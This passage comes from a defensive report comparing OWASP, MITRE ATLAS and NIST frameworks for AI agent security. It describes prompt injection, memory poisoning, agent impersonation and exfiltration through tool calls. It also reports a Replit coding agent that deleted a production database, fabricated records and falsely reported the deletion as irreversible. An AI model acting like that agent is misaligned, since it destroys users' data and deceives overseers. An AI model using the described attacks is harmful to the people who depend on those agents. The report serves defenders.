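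OWASP's main safeguards are to validate content before the agent stores it and to isolate and encrypt the store. Encryption stops an outsider from altering the files, but it doesn't help when the agent itself saves a hostile note, as happened with Gemini. Validation has to catch such notes, which is difficult because a false statement can look exactly like a true one. It is easier to record where each memory came from and to keep strangers' text out of memories that can trigger a payment or a deletion.

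### Insecure Inter-Agent Communication (ASI07)

Agents in a multi-agent system send each other plans, requests and results, often over an internal channel that neither checks the sender nor detects changes. An attacker who reaches that channel can forge or alter messages, or resend old ones. Sotiropoulos gives a scenario based on Agent2Agent (A2A), a communication protocol in which each agent publishes a description of itself so that others can find it. The attacker copies a trusted agent's description and uses it to register a fake agent. Other agents accept the fake agent and send it messages, so the attacker can read or change the instructions that pass through it.

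This scenario is hypothetical, but some real connections between agents and their tools have comparable weaknesses. OWASP notes in the documentation for its agent scoring system that researchers found many MCP servers accepting connections from anyone on the same local network.

The main safeguards are digital signatures on messages and mutual authentication, where each agent proves its identity to the other. These well-understood techniques should stop the fake agent, as long as it can't get a valid identity from the registry. But they don't establish that a message is safe to act on. In the earlier travel example, the booking agent could verify the search agent's signature and still receive the instruction planted on the hotel's web page. OWASP therefore also asks for "semantic validation", a check on what the message means. This is much harder because an LLM doing the checking can also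 be fooled. Where possible, a developer can have the search agent return only fixed fields, such as a price and a date, which ordinary code can check.

### Cascading Failures (ASI08)

A cascading failure begins with one fault and spreads through connected agents, each of which acts on the previous one's output. In Sotiropoulos's example, an agent that monitors a company's network misclassifies ordinary traffic as the start of a coordinated attack. Other agents accept the alert and follow automated procedures that shut down services and disconnect parts of the network, causing an outage.

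The original fault may be a poisoned memory, a malicious prompt or a corrupted tool response, but Snyk's *Cascading Failures* points out that the entry is distinct because of how the fault spreads. Agents are prone to spreading faults because they exchange ordinary language. A conventional program often rejects data in the wrong format, but a false alert in good English looks no different from a true one. Each agent that repeats it can also make it seem better supported.

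Safeguards can't prevent every initial error, so they limit how far one can spread. OWASP suggests rate limits and dividing agents into separate groups. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI08* adds circuit breakers between the agent that plans and the one that executes, which stop automated action when something looks wrong. In the network example, the defence agents might be allowed to isolate three machines before a person has to confirm the attack. However, a real attacker could spread to other machines while the agents wait. The right limit depends on whether a false shutdown or a slow response would do more damage, so a hospital and an online shop may reasonably choose different limits.

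### Human trust and rogue agents (ASI09 and ASI10)

Human-Agent Trust Exploitation covers cases where people approve something harmful because an agent's explanation sounds convincing. Sotiropoulos describes an assistant that tells a finance employee a supplier payment is safe because "policy requirements were verified". A poisoned memory has influenced that check, and the employee approves a fraudulent payment.

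The risk in this entry weakens human approval, a safeguard that several other entries depend on, because approval achieves little if the person knows only what the agent reports. OWASP advises logging where information came from. For the payment, the approver should see the supplier's record and the result of the policy check directly from the payment system rather than in the agent's summary.

A rogue agent departs from its intended purpose and keeps acting, and it may evade the people who monitor it. Repeated injections, a compromised component or gradual drift can cause this, so it can happen without an attacker. OWASP's example is the Replit coding assistant that deleted a production database. According to Sotiropoulos, the assistant had invented a maintenance task for itself. Help Net Security adds that it fabricated thousands of records and falsely reported that the deletion was irreversible.

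Jason Lemkin, the user whose database the agent deleted, accused it of hiding the deletion and lying about it. Sotiropoulos warns against seeing this as a Terminator film, and points to OpenAI research suggesting that an emphasis on supplying answers leads models to make up more. The agent's motive makes little difference to someone trying to recover the data, because its report was false and anyone who relied on it might have given up on data that could be recovered.

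OWASP recommends treating unusual behaviour by an agent as a company would treat an insider threat, an employee who misuses access, and watching for unexpected tool use or new communication partners. Monitoring should use logs that the agent can't edit, since its own report of what it did may be wrong. OWASP also calls for a shutdown mechanism outside the agent's control, such as cutting off its network access, because an agent may keep running after a command to stop. For the Replit case, though, the simplest protection is to withhold permission to delete production data, as described under Excessive Agency.

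### Ten risks or one?

According to Help Net Security, the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance* (version 2.01, June 2026) maps prompt injection to six of the ten categories. Much of the list may therefore describe one attack at different stages. Instructions injected through an email could change an agent's goal, lead it to misuse a tool with someone else's credentials, enter its memory and reach other agents through its messages. An incident database that allows several labels per incident would count that attack under five or six categories.

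The ten risks are not all forms of prompt injection, even if it is the most common starting point for several of them. A perfect defence against it would have stopped EchoLeak and the attack on Auto-GPT, but the backdoor in LiteLLM would still have worked because it was ordinary malicious code. An attacker could still impersonate an agent on a channel without authentication, a monitoring agent could still raise a false alarm, and Replit's assistant could still have deleted the database.

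The ten risks overlap. Some entries describe a way into the system (a poisoned component), some a weakness that makes an attack worse (an inherited credential) and some an effect (a cascade). OWASP says that some repetition between risks in its scoring system is intentional because real incidents share causes. The categories are most useful for deciding where to intervene. A company that can't stop an injection may still be able to block the tool call, keep the text out of memory or stop the next agent from acting on it. But it should not add up ten separate risk estimates, because the same incident may be counted in several of them.

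### What the later documents add

The June 2026 report mainly adds evidence. Help Net Security notes that the previous year's edition listed plausible threats, while the new one cites recorded flaws, suppliers' warnings and breach reports for nearly every category. Much of this evidence concerns coding agents, which make up 28 of the 53 projects that OWASP tracks. The workflow platform n8n had the most security advisories, with 57, followed by Claude Code with 22 and AutoGPT with 15. These counts are a poor measure of relative safety, because a popular project that looks for flaws and discloses them will have more advisories than one that does neither.

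OWASP's *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, published in November 2026, is a guide for developers and defenders. It covers the design of single-agent and multi-agent systems, identity and access, runtime protection, the supply chain and testing. The guide is meant to help teams build safeguards once they have used the Top 10 to decide which problems matter.

The Agent Control Standard (ACS) covers how to enforce those safeguards while an agent is running. It began outside OWASP in May 2026, and the OWASP GenAI Security Project announced its donation in September. According to OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, the standard defines how agent platforms expose middleware hooks, which are points in the agent's loop where other code can step in. An organisation writes its policies as declarations, separately from the agent, and can reuse them on different platforms.

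For example, a policy might forbid an inbox agent from sending messages outside the company. When the model requests such a message, the platform pauses at the hook and checks the request against the policy. If the request fails the check, the tool doesn't run. This follows the advice to keep the final decision outside the model.

Enforcement is one of the standard's three layers, which TechIntelPro's *Agent Control Standard Launches Open Framework for AI Governance* (2026) lists as Instrument, Trace and Inspect. The hooks belong to the Instrument layer. The project is also working on common formats for recording an agent's actions and for keeping a live inventory of its components, according to 01net's *Agent Control Standard Launches Open Framework for Runtime Governance of AI Agents*.

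The Agent Control Standard can enforce only the rules that an organisation writes, and only where a platform provides hooks. Part of the enforcement also seemed to be future work when the project wrote the roadmap in its repository, because extensions that would let MCP and A2A deny or modify operations were not scheduled until the third version. The project also plans a "guardian agent" to oversee other agents. If that agent uses an LLM to judge requests, attackers can try to fool it too, so fixed rules are safer wherever they are precise enough.

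### Scoring a flaw in an agent

Security teams usually rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives a severity from 0 to 10. That score doesn't fully reflect what an agent can do with a flaw. In March 2026 OWASP released version 0.8 of its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which starts with the CVSS score and adds an amount for the agent's abilities:

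uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (F ÷ 10) × T

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × M

F is the sum of ten factors, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. They include autonomy, tools, memory across sessions and contact with other agents. T reflects how far attackers have got in exploiting the flaw, from 0.5 if it is theoretical to 1 if they are actively exploiting it. M reflects the safeguards, from 1 if they are weak or absent to 0.67 if they are strong.

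OWASP gives the example of an attacker who gradually changes the goal of a long-running assistant. The flaw has a CVSS score of only 2.1, and F is 6.5. T is 0.97 because a demonstration of the attack has been published, so the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98. Without safeguards, the final score is 7.1, which raises the flaw from low severity to high. Most of the score comes from the agent's abilities, so OWASP recommends restricting those before working on the underlying flaw. Turning off long-term memory, for instance, would reduce F to 5.5 and the score to 6.3, which is medium.

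The method is less useful for deciding what to fix first. These are four of OWASP's ten worked examples, all with M at 1:

| Risk | CVSS | F | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal and instruction manipulation | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| Memory and context manipulation | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 |
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 |

Under CVSS, the ten examples range from low to critical, with three rated critical. Under AIVSS, seven are critical and the other three are high. OWASP also tells users to treat scores within the same severity band as equivalent, which leaves those seven tied. Strong safeguards lower the whole score by multiplying it by 0.67, so a system that has them can't score above 6.7, or medium, however dangerous the flaw. OWASP describes the 0.67 as provisional and wants to adjust it with data from real use.

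The scoring system has its own list of ten risks, which differs from the agentic Top 10. It includes agents whose actions nobody can trace, but has no separate entry for rogue agents or misplaced human trust. Goal manipulation comes first in one list and last in the other. Although both lists come from OWASP, a team that uses both has to match up their entries.

### Security vendors and peer review

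Many of the people who write this guidance work for companies that sell protection against the risks it describes. Keren Katz, who co-led the agentic list, manages AI security at Tenable. The co-lead of the entry on memory poisoning works at Cisco and illustrated it with Cisco research. Steve Wilson, who founded the LLM list and sits on the project's board, is an executive at the security company Exabeam. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do*, advises readers to keep both of Wilson's roles in mind. In September 2026 the project also announced four new sponsors, F5, WitnessAI, Evoke Security and Mondoo.

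Contributors can use the finished list to sell products. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* matches features of the company's product to five entries. This doesn't make the entries wrong, and people who investigate attacks for a living know things that other volunteers don't. But vendors benefit if buyers see many separate risks that each call for a product, and problems that no product solves may have fewer advocates.

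OWASP's main counterweight is review. Sotiropoulos names eleven members of an expert board that examined the agentic list. They include Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the lead author of its attack taxonomy, and two researchers from Britain's Alan Turing Institute. Six others work for Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, Cisco or Zenity, which all sell cloud services or security products. The wider consultation also reached buyers such as Airbus, the bank ABN AMRO and the pest control company Rentokil, which have a reason to object to expensive advice that achieves little.

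Reviewers can catch technical errors, weak examples and recommendations that favour one product. The involvement of several competing vendors also makes it hard for any one of them to control the text. Review is less likely to correct a bias that most participants share. Some reviewers also have several roles. Michael Bargury of Zenity, for example, sat on the review board, co-leads the scoring system and spoke for the Agent Control Standard at its launch. These roles are public, but because of this overlap the documents do not independently confirm each other.

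Vendors have a commercial interest in recommending monitoring and filtering, so a buyer should ask for test results before paying for either. They gain less from advice to give an agent fewer tools and narrower permissions, because a company can often do that with the software it already has.

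## MITRE ATLAS

MITRE sorts the entries in ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) by what an attacker does, from studying a target to causing harm, whereas OWASP mostly sorts risks by what is wrong with a system. MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older database of attackers' methods against ordinary computer systems, so people who know one can quickly learn to use the other.

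### How ATLAS adapts ATT&CK

Both frameworks are matrices. Each column is a tactic, an attacker's goal at one stage, such as getting into a system or stealing data. The cells below it are techniques, or ways to reach that goal, and some techniques are divided into sub-techniques. The columns run roughly in the order of an attack, but Rees's study guide, *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, warns against reading them as a timeline because attackers skip columns and return to earlier ones. A technique that serves two goals appears in two columns.

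ATLAS lists LLM Prompt Injection as a technique in the Execution column. MITRE distinguishes direct and indirect injection, as other frameworks do, and adds a triggered form, which a user's action or a system event sets off. The entry links to mitigations, such as logging the AI system's activity. Case studies link to the techniques the attackers used, so a reader can go from a technique to an attack and back.

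Fourteen of the 16 tactics come from ATT&CK, and the other two, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, are specific to AI. MITRE (2026) defines AI Model Access as gaining some level of access to a model, from using a product that contains it to knowing all its internals. AI Attack Staging covers preparations such as training a substitute model, poisoning the target model or crafting inputs that will mislead it.

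MITRE kept the names of the tactics that ATLAS shares with ATT&CK but rewrote many of the definitions. *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a CyberDefenders guide for security analysts, therefore overstates the overlap when it describes most of these tactics as copied verbatim. In ATLAS, Defense Evasion means avoiding AI-enabled security software, such as a malware detector that uses machine learning. Persistence, which means keeping access to a system, often involves leaving behind poisoned training data or an altered model. MITRE also gives the ATT&CK identifier of each shared tactic, so a team can describe an attack that starts with a stolen password and ends with a manipulated model as one chain.

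ATLAS describes only what adversaries do, so accidents don't belong there. That excludes the Replit deletion, which OWASP gives as an example of a rogue agent.

### A case study as a chain of techniques

One of the older case studies is a 2020 exercise by Microsoft's red team. The target was an internal model that decided automatically whether to grant requests for cloud resources. CyberDefenders gives an account of the attack, and its steps correspond to these entries in the matrix:

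1. The team sent the model many queries through its API, the interface that other programs use to reach it, and collected the answers. This is the AI Model Access tactic.
2. It used the answers to build a working copy of the model. The technique is Create Proxy AI Model, under AI Attack Staging.
3. It searched for inputs that the copy handled wrongly. This is Craft Adversarial Data, also under AI Attack Staging.
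4. It sent those inputs to the real model, which approved requests it should have refused. The technique is Evade AI Model, and the tactic it serves here is Impact.

A defender could have noticed the chain from the burst of queries at the start or the odd inputs at the end. According to CyberDefenders, most security teams would miss both, because they neither log queries to their models nor watch for sudden rises in low-confidence answers. The third step needs no contact with the victim, and MITRE observes that such offline preparation is difficult to mitigate.

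OWASP's LLM list is less helpful for this purpose. Its Unbounded Consumption entry covers the copying of models but does not mention that a copy can help an attacker fool the original.

Newer cases involve LLMs. Zenity Labs, the research arm of the agent security company Zenity, contributed one in which an employee asks Microsoft 365 Copilot for a supplier's bank details. An outsider has injected text that makes Copilot give fraudulent details instead, so the payment goes to the wrong account. The attacker doesn't need to break into anyone's account or build a copy of the model, so a company that watched only for signs of the 2020 attack would see nothing unusual.

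### What counts as evidence

In September 2025 MITRE began labeling each technique with a maturity level based on the evidence that someone has used it. The definitions come from MITRE's *Updates* (2025), and the examples come from its 2026 data.

| Level | Evidence needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | The technique has worked in a research or academic setting | Searching journals and conference papers for details of a target's AI |
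| Demonstrated | It has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system | Searching pre-print repositories for the same details |
| Realized | A threat actor has used it in a real incident against an AI-enabled system | Acquiring public models, datasets or other AI artifacts |

The labels reflect the strength of MITRE's evidence for a technique, not how difficult, common or damaging it is. In the first two examples, reading a journal is no harder than reading a pre-print, and any attacker can do either, but MITRE has stronger evidence for one of them. A Realized technique isn't necessarily common, since a single incident is enough to qualify. In one MITRE case study, an attack on a facial recognition system used by a foreign tax authority led to losses of more than $77 million, but a trivial incident would get the same label.

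The evidence rule still makes ATLAS more credible. A security manager who asks for money to protect an agent's memory can point to a specific attack and explain how it worked. The rule also keeps out threats that exist only in a vendor's marketing. Because MITRE doesn't rank techniques, it can include prompt injection based on an example, without estimating how often it happens. It therefore avoids OWASP's difficulty in reconciling votes with incident counts.

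ATLAS is poor at anticipating new attacks, because somebody has to carry out an attack, or at least build it in a laboratory, and then publish enough detail for MITRE to describe it. OWASP could include the hypothetical fake agent in its agentic list because the scenario was plausible, but plausibility alone doesn't meet even the lowest level in MITRE's definitions. Attacks that victims don't disclose also leave gaps in ATLAS, as they do in OWASP's incident data.

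The delay is shorter than it would be if MITRE accepted only real incidents, because a research result is enough for the Feasible level. But a team that uses the maturity filter MITRE has added to show only Realized techniques will not see those that researchers have found but criminals have not yet used. That may be sensible for deciding what to monitor this month, but it is a poor basis for designing a system that will run for years, because attackers may adopt techniques during that time that are only Feasible today.

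### Growth and the monthly schedule

MITRE created the first version, the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, with Microsoft and others in 2020 and launched it as ATLAS in 2021. The table's 2021 figures come from MITRE (2021), and its September 2025 figures come from MITRE's update page. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* quotes the November figures from MITRE's changelog. For May 2026, the numbers of techniques and case studies come from CyberDefenders, and the number of mitigations comes from EC-Council, which certifies security professionals. EC-Council also gives a total of 170 techniques, which evidently includes sub-techniques.

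| Version | Date | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0.0 | June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | not given | 13 |
| 5.0.0 | September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| 5.1.0 | November 2025 | 16 | 84 | 56 | 32 | 42 |
| 2026.05 | May 2026 | 16 | 101 | about 69 | 35 | 57 |

ATLAS gained 36 techniques in its first four years and 35 in the eight months after September 2025. The totals depend partly on how many people are writing entries, so faster growth doesn't necessarily mean that attackers are inventing techniques faster. In 2024 MITRE set up a project called Secure AI, through which companies could contribute. Cunningham and Dotter credit it with helping to add or develop more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies.

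MITRE imported 14 tactics from ATT&CK in 2021. The number has hardly changed, but the creation dates in MITRE's current data suggest that it later replaced the imported tactics with its own versions. Ten of these versions date from January 2022. Privilege Escalation and Credential Access followed in October 2023, and Command and Control, which covers communication with compromised systems, in April 2024. Lateral Movement, which covers moving from one system to others, dates from October 2025. Its definition mentions AI agents as valuable targets because they often have more permissions than ordinary user accounts.

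Counts of what ATLAS contains need a version number, and even then they can be wrong. The online overview *MITRE ATLAS* gives version 5.4.0, from February 2026, the same totals as version 5.1.0, although MITRE had added techniques in the meantime. MITRE's own changelog or data file is the safest source.

MITRE used to update ATLAS irregularly. The ATLAS update page lists 18 updates between June 2021 and October 2025, with none between March and October 2024. MITRE has since moved to monthly releases, numbered by year and month, which Cunningham and Dotter announced in May 2026. However, the July data file still lists 27 May as its last-modified date, and EC-Council was still quoting the May totals in August. A monthly schedule shortens the wait for entries that are ready, but it doesn't guarantee new ones every month.

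MITRE has also begun publishing rapid analyses of new incidents, such as *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026), which covers the open-source agent OpenClaw. A knowledge graph of ATLAS is now available for people who find such a large matrix hard to search. It stores entries together with the links between them, so a user could start from a case study, follow the links to its techniques and collect the mitigations for each. MITRE has also published code for an AI agent that uses the graph to answer questions about ATLAS.

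### Techniques for attacking agents

Many of the recent additions to ATLAS concern agents. For version 5.0.0, Zenity contributed 14 techniques and sub-techniques adapted from its own open-source matrix. MITRE also renamed its technique for compromising LLM plugins to AI Agent Tool Invocation. Zenity's techniques cover an attack from preparation to theft, and the inbox agent from earlier can illustrate them.

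An attacker might begin with Discover AI Agent Configuration, which means finding out what data the agent can reach, which tools it has and what triggers it. An incoming email may be enough to trigger the inbox agent. The attacker now knows how to get text to the model and which tool could send data out.

The next technique is AI Agent Context Poisoning, which has two sub-techniques. In the Thread form, hostile instructions affect the rest of one conversation, which may extend over several sessions. In the Memory form, they carry over into future conversations. OWASP covers both in its entry on memory and context poisoning, but the difference matters when recovering from an attack, because deleting the conversation removes a poisoned thread but not a poisoned memory. An attacker can also modify the agent's configuration files, which affects every agent that uses the same files.

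The ATLAS technique for the theft itself is Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation. The attacker's prompt gets the agent to call a tool that can write or send something, and the stolen data goes out in the tool's inputs, such as the text of an email, a new document or an update to a customer record. Zenity also includes generated images as a possible channel. A monitoring system that looks for unfamiliar programs or connections may miss this, because the agent is using an approved tool in the normal way. A better check compares what the tool sends, and to whom, with what the user asked for.

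Other entries in the set deal with credentials. An attacker can search an agent's configuration for them, or ask an assistant that uses retrieval-augmented generation to find passwords left in a company's internal documents. The second method is called RAG Credential Harvesting. The documents may have been safe enough while nobody could find them, but a tool that searches all of them makes the passwords easy to find.

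Zenity helped add more techniques in early 2026. In AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning, an attacker places hostile content where an agent's tool will later fetch it. AI Agent Clickbait covers web pages that lure a browser-using agent into clicking a link or copying malicious code. In another technique, an attacker uses an agent's tools to destroy data.

The AI Service API technique takes ATLAS beyond attacks on AI systems, because it covers attackers using an AI service as a means of communication. It is based on SesameOp, a backdoor that received commands through OpenAI's Assistants API. Attackers normally need their own server to control the machines they have broken into, and defenders look for connections to such servers. SesameOp's traffic went to a legitimate AI service, so it could pass for ordinary use.

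Like the vendors that help write OWASP's lists, Zenity has a commercial interest in the result. But outsiders can judge these entries more easily than a vote on which risks matter, because each entry describes a specific action and has a maturity label.

### Cisco's criticism

The networking and security company Cisco considers ATLAS too narrow for modern AI systems. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade et al., 2025) compares ATLAS with NIST's attack taxonomy, OWASP's lists and Cisco's own framework on seven dimensions. ATLAS gets a "Yes" for AI security and a "Partial" for both the AI life cycle and supply chains. It gets a "No" for systems with several agents and tools, for content safety, for input other than text and for combining all these subjects in one framework.

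Chang and colleagues propose a replacement with 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 sub-techniques. One objective, Communication Compromise, includes impersonating an agent, altering messages between components and tampering with the results of tool calls. They aim to anticipate emerging risks as well as record existing ones. ATLAS's evidence rule limits how far it can do this, because a weakness in how agents coordinate gets no entry until someone has shown that it can be exploited.

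Cisco's framework received a "Yes" on all seven dimensions, but Cisco chose the dimensions and did the scoring. Some of the criticism also concerns things ATLAS was never meant to do. For example, a knowledge base of attacks has no particular reason to classify toxic content, and a company can get that classification from another document.

The "No" for agents and tools is more serious, but it was already too harsh when Cisco published it in December 2025. Three months earlier, MITRE had added techniques for discovering an agent's tools, collecting data through them and using them to send data out. Chang and colleagues hid this progress by putting tools and multi-agent systems on the same line. "Partial" would have been fairer, and the additions of early 2026 strengthen that case.

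Cisco's point is stronger for orchestration, the way several agents divide and coordinate their work. Zenity's techniques mostly describe an attacker who manipulates one agent and its tools, data or memory. They don't include forging a message from one agent to another or exploiting the way a coordinator delegates tasks. An analyst can describe some of these attacks by combining existing entries. In the travel example, the search agent's report carries an indirect prompt injection to the booking agent. But that description omits that the booking agent trusted the report because of who sent it, and a defender would need to change that trust.

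### AI techniques in ATT&CK

ATT&CK originally covered attacks on ordinary computer systems, and ATLAS covered attacks on AI. That division became less clear when version 20 of ATT&CK, released on 13 October 2026, added what MITRE's *Updates* (2026) calls AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques to the part that covers company networks. Rees lists Direct Prompt Injection and Indirect Prompt Injection among the new entries, both under Execution.

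These are attacks on AI systems, but ATT&CK also covers attackers who use AI as a tool against any kind of target. Two such entries, Query Public AI Services and Generate Content, predate version 20. The new version also lists an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure among its campaigns. MITRE has been cautious about such additions. Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) explains that ATT&CK classifies behaviour, and that AI makes attacks faster and cheaper while the underlying actions stay the same. Phishing therefore falls under the same category whether a person or an LLM wrote the email.

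This keeps the matrix manageable but incomplete. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) reports that Anthropic matched the activity of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity to ATT&CK techniques. About two thirds had used AI to prepare attacks, for instance by writing malware, and 6.5% had used it to move through a network they had already entered. The least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, because AI could carry out steps that the attackers couldn't have managed themselves. This makes a wide range of techniques a less reliable sign of a skilled attacker, though analysts often treat it as one.

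Anthropic concluded that ATT&CK does not fully capture what makes these attackers dangerous. Its study predates ATT&CK version 20, but adding techniques solves only part of the problem. An AI system that links twenty steps with little human help may produce the same list of techniques as a person who spends a month on them, but it leaves defenders much less time to respond. ATLAS doesn't fill this gap either, because it mainly covers attacks on AI.

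Because ATT&CK and ATLAS now overlap on prompt injection, analysts who monitor company networks and already label their alerts with ATT&CK techniques can record an injection without adopting a second framework. ATT&CK is now a general reference that includes some attacks on AI, while ATLAS remains the more detailed, specialist source on models and agents. ATT&CK has no tactics for gaining access to a model or preparing an attack on one, so an analyst would still need ATLAS to describe the 2020 attack on Microsoft's model fully.

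The drawback is that one attack can have two labels. ATLAS treats direct and indirect prompt injection as variants of one technique, while ATT&CK lists them as separate techniques. A company that counts incidents by technique has to choose one system or convert between them. The tactics have also begun to diverge. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) records that ATT&CK replaced Defense Evasion with two tactics, Stealth and Defense Impairment, in April 2026. ATLAS still had the old tactic in July, so a team that combines the two matrices has to decide which new tactic applies.

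## NIST's published attack taxonomy and AI profiles

ATLAS describes an attack as a series of actions. NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (March 2025), classifies an attack by the system it targets and by what the attacker wants, controls and knows. NIST's other main AI documents are about managing risk: the AI Risk Management Framework, its profile for generative AI, and a draft profile that applies NIST's general cybersecurity guidance to AI.

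### How the taxonomy sorts attacks

Vassilev and colleagues first classify attacks by the type of AI system, predictive or generative. Predictive systems, such as spam filters, produce a label or a number. Most industrial applications were still predictive in early 2025. The chapter on predictive systems is 30 pages long, and the one on generative systems is 21.

An attack can happen during the model's training or after its deployment. The attacker may want to make the system unusable (an availability breakdown), make it produce the output they want (an integrity violation) or get information out of it (a privacy compromise, which includes stealing the model itself). For generative systems, the taxonomy adds misuse enablement, where someone gets around the restrictions on what a model may produce.

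Capabilities are what an attacker can control. In a generative system, these may be the training data, the model's parameters, the documents and web pages the model reads while running, or only the attacker's queries. The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where they know the training data and the model's design, to black-box, where they know little or nothing about how the system works.

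In a simple poisoning attack on spam filters, described in 2008, the attacker creates spam containing long runs of words that are common in legitimate mail. A filter trained on these messages learns to treat the words as signs of spam and blocks so much genuine mail that it becomes useless. The table compares this with the indirect prompt injection against the inbox agent, where a stranger uses an email to instruct the agent to forward the user's messages.

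| Criterion | Poisoning the spam filter | Injection into the inbox agent |
|---|---|---|
| Type of system | Predictive | Generative |
| Stage | Training | Deployment |
| Goal | Availability breakdown | Privacy compromise |
| Capability | Control of part of the training data | Control of a resource the model reads (the email) |
| Knowledge | White-box | Black-box |
| NIST identifier | NISTAML.013, Data Poisoning | NISTAML.015, Indirect Prompt Injection |

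The entries under knowledge describe these versions of the attacks and could differ for other versions. The researchers who attacked the spam filter knew its training method and data, but an attacker without that knowledge can sometimes prepare poisoned examples on a substitute model and use them against the real one. The goal of indirect prompt injection also varies with the hidden instruction, so the taxonomy lists the attack under availability, integrity and privacy with the same identifier. A team that records only the identifier will not know afterwards what the attacker was trying to do.

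None of the criteria covers the agent's own permissions, so an injection that leaks one sentence from a chatbot can have the same classification as one that empties a mailbox. The taxonomy also leaves out accidents, such as Replit's deletion of a database, and conventional attacks on the software around a model, such as the backdoor in LiteLLM.

### Two paragraphs on agents

The taxonomy's section on agent security is only two paragraphs long, in a main text of 60 pages. The first paragraph describes how an agent's loop works. The second describes how agents are open to direct and indirect prompt injection, and how their tools may let an attacker run code or steal data. Vassilev and colleagues considered research on agent security to be at an early stage.

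Agents also come up briefly elsewhere. The pages on indirect injection mention hijacking, where an agent performs the attacker's task instead of, or as well as, the user's. A list of benchmarks includes AgentDojo, which tests whether instructions hidden in a tool's results can hijack an agent.

NIST's taxonomy has no separate identifier for memory poisoning. The closest match is knowledge base poisoning, in which an attacker plants text in the documents that an application searches. Researchers have shown that a single crafted document can be enough for this attack to work. An analyst could file memory poisoning under indirect prompt injection, but that label would not show that the attack continues in later sessions. The taxonomy's division into training and deployment doesn't help either, because memory poisoning targets a deployed agent but has a lasting effect, as poisoning training data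 does. NIST has since begun separate work on agents.

### What the taxonomy says about defences

Vassilev and colleagues say that the known defences can guarantee little. Modern cryptography often has proofs of security under stated conditions, but widely used machine learning methods don't. Developers adopt most defences because they seem to work, and a new attack can show that a defence is ineffective.

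This has happened repeatedly with adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting such inputs. Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 defences by designing attacks for each of them. Three kinds of defence have held up better, but all have costs:

- Adversarial training adds manipulated examples to the training data. It usually makes the model less accurate on normal inputs.
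- Randomised smoothing adds random noise to an input many times and takes the most common answer. It can prove that small changes won't alter the answer, but typically only for some inputs.
- Formal verification proves mathematically that a network resists certain changes. It is expensive and does not scale well to large models.

Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if an LLM has any probability of showing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt exists that will trigger it. Safety training that makes the behaviour rarer without removing it therefore leaves the model open to attack. Testing before release is still worthwhile, because it can close the easier routes and make an attack take more effort than most attackers will put in. But a good test result may overstate how well the model will resist attackers who have more time, resources or luck than the testers.

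Real attackers can also be less sophisticated than researchers expect. One study examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples among them. The attackers used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring images, with no sign of the mathematical optimisation common in research. A defence tested only against optimised attacks could miss the ones a company is most likely to face.

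The taxonomy advises developers to assume that prompt injection will succeed if a model reads untrusted content. They could use several LLMs with different permissions, or let a model reach untrusted data only through a narrow, well-defined interface. OWASP gave similar advice more than a year later, in its 2026 list.

### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) gives organisations of any size and in any sector a process for deciding which risks to accept. Congress asked for such a framework in a 2020 law. Security is only part of one of the seven qualities NIST expects of a trustworthy system, and the others include safety, privacy and fairness. These qualities can conflict, and Vassilev and colleagues note that a model hardened against attack may be less accurate and less fair.

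The core of the framework consists of four functions. A shop that wants its chatbot to issue refunds might apply them as follows:

1. Govern: managers decide who is responsible for the chatbot, who can approve its release and who can shut it down.
2. Map: the team describes what the chatbot is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. It notes that customers can write anything to a model that has access to a refund tool.
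3. Measure: testers find out how often a customer can obtain a refund that the shop does not owe.
4. Manage: the team decides whether to fix the problem, accept it or remove the refund tool, and it keeps watching the system after release.

Govern applies throughout, while an organisation can repeat the other functions for each system and at different stages of the system's life. NIST divides the functions into categories and subcategories, each describing an outcome. A companion Playbook suggests ways to achieve those outcomes, but NIST calls it "neither a checklist nor set of steps to be followed in its entirety". Two companies can follow the framework and end up with very different safeguards, so a buyer can learn little about a product's security from a supplier's statement that it uses the framework.

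### The Generative AI Profile

NIST's AI 600-1 profile, by Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, applies the AI Risk Management Framework to generative AI. It lists 12 risks and more than 200 suggested actions for managing them.

| Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Confabulation | False content that a model presents confidently |
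| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, incitement and advice on harming oneself or others |
| Data privacy | Leaks or unauthorised use of personal and sensitive data |
| Environmental impacts | The resources used to train and run models |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Discrimination, uneven performance between groups and overly uniform output |
| Human-AI configuration | Poor arrangements between people and AI, such as excessive trust |
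| Information integrity | Misinformation and disinformation, especially on a large scale |
| Information security | Help for hackers, and attacks on the AI system itself |
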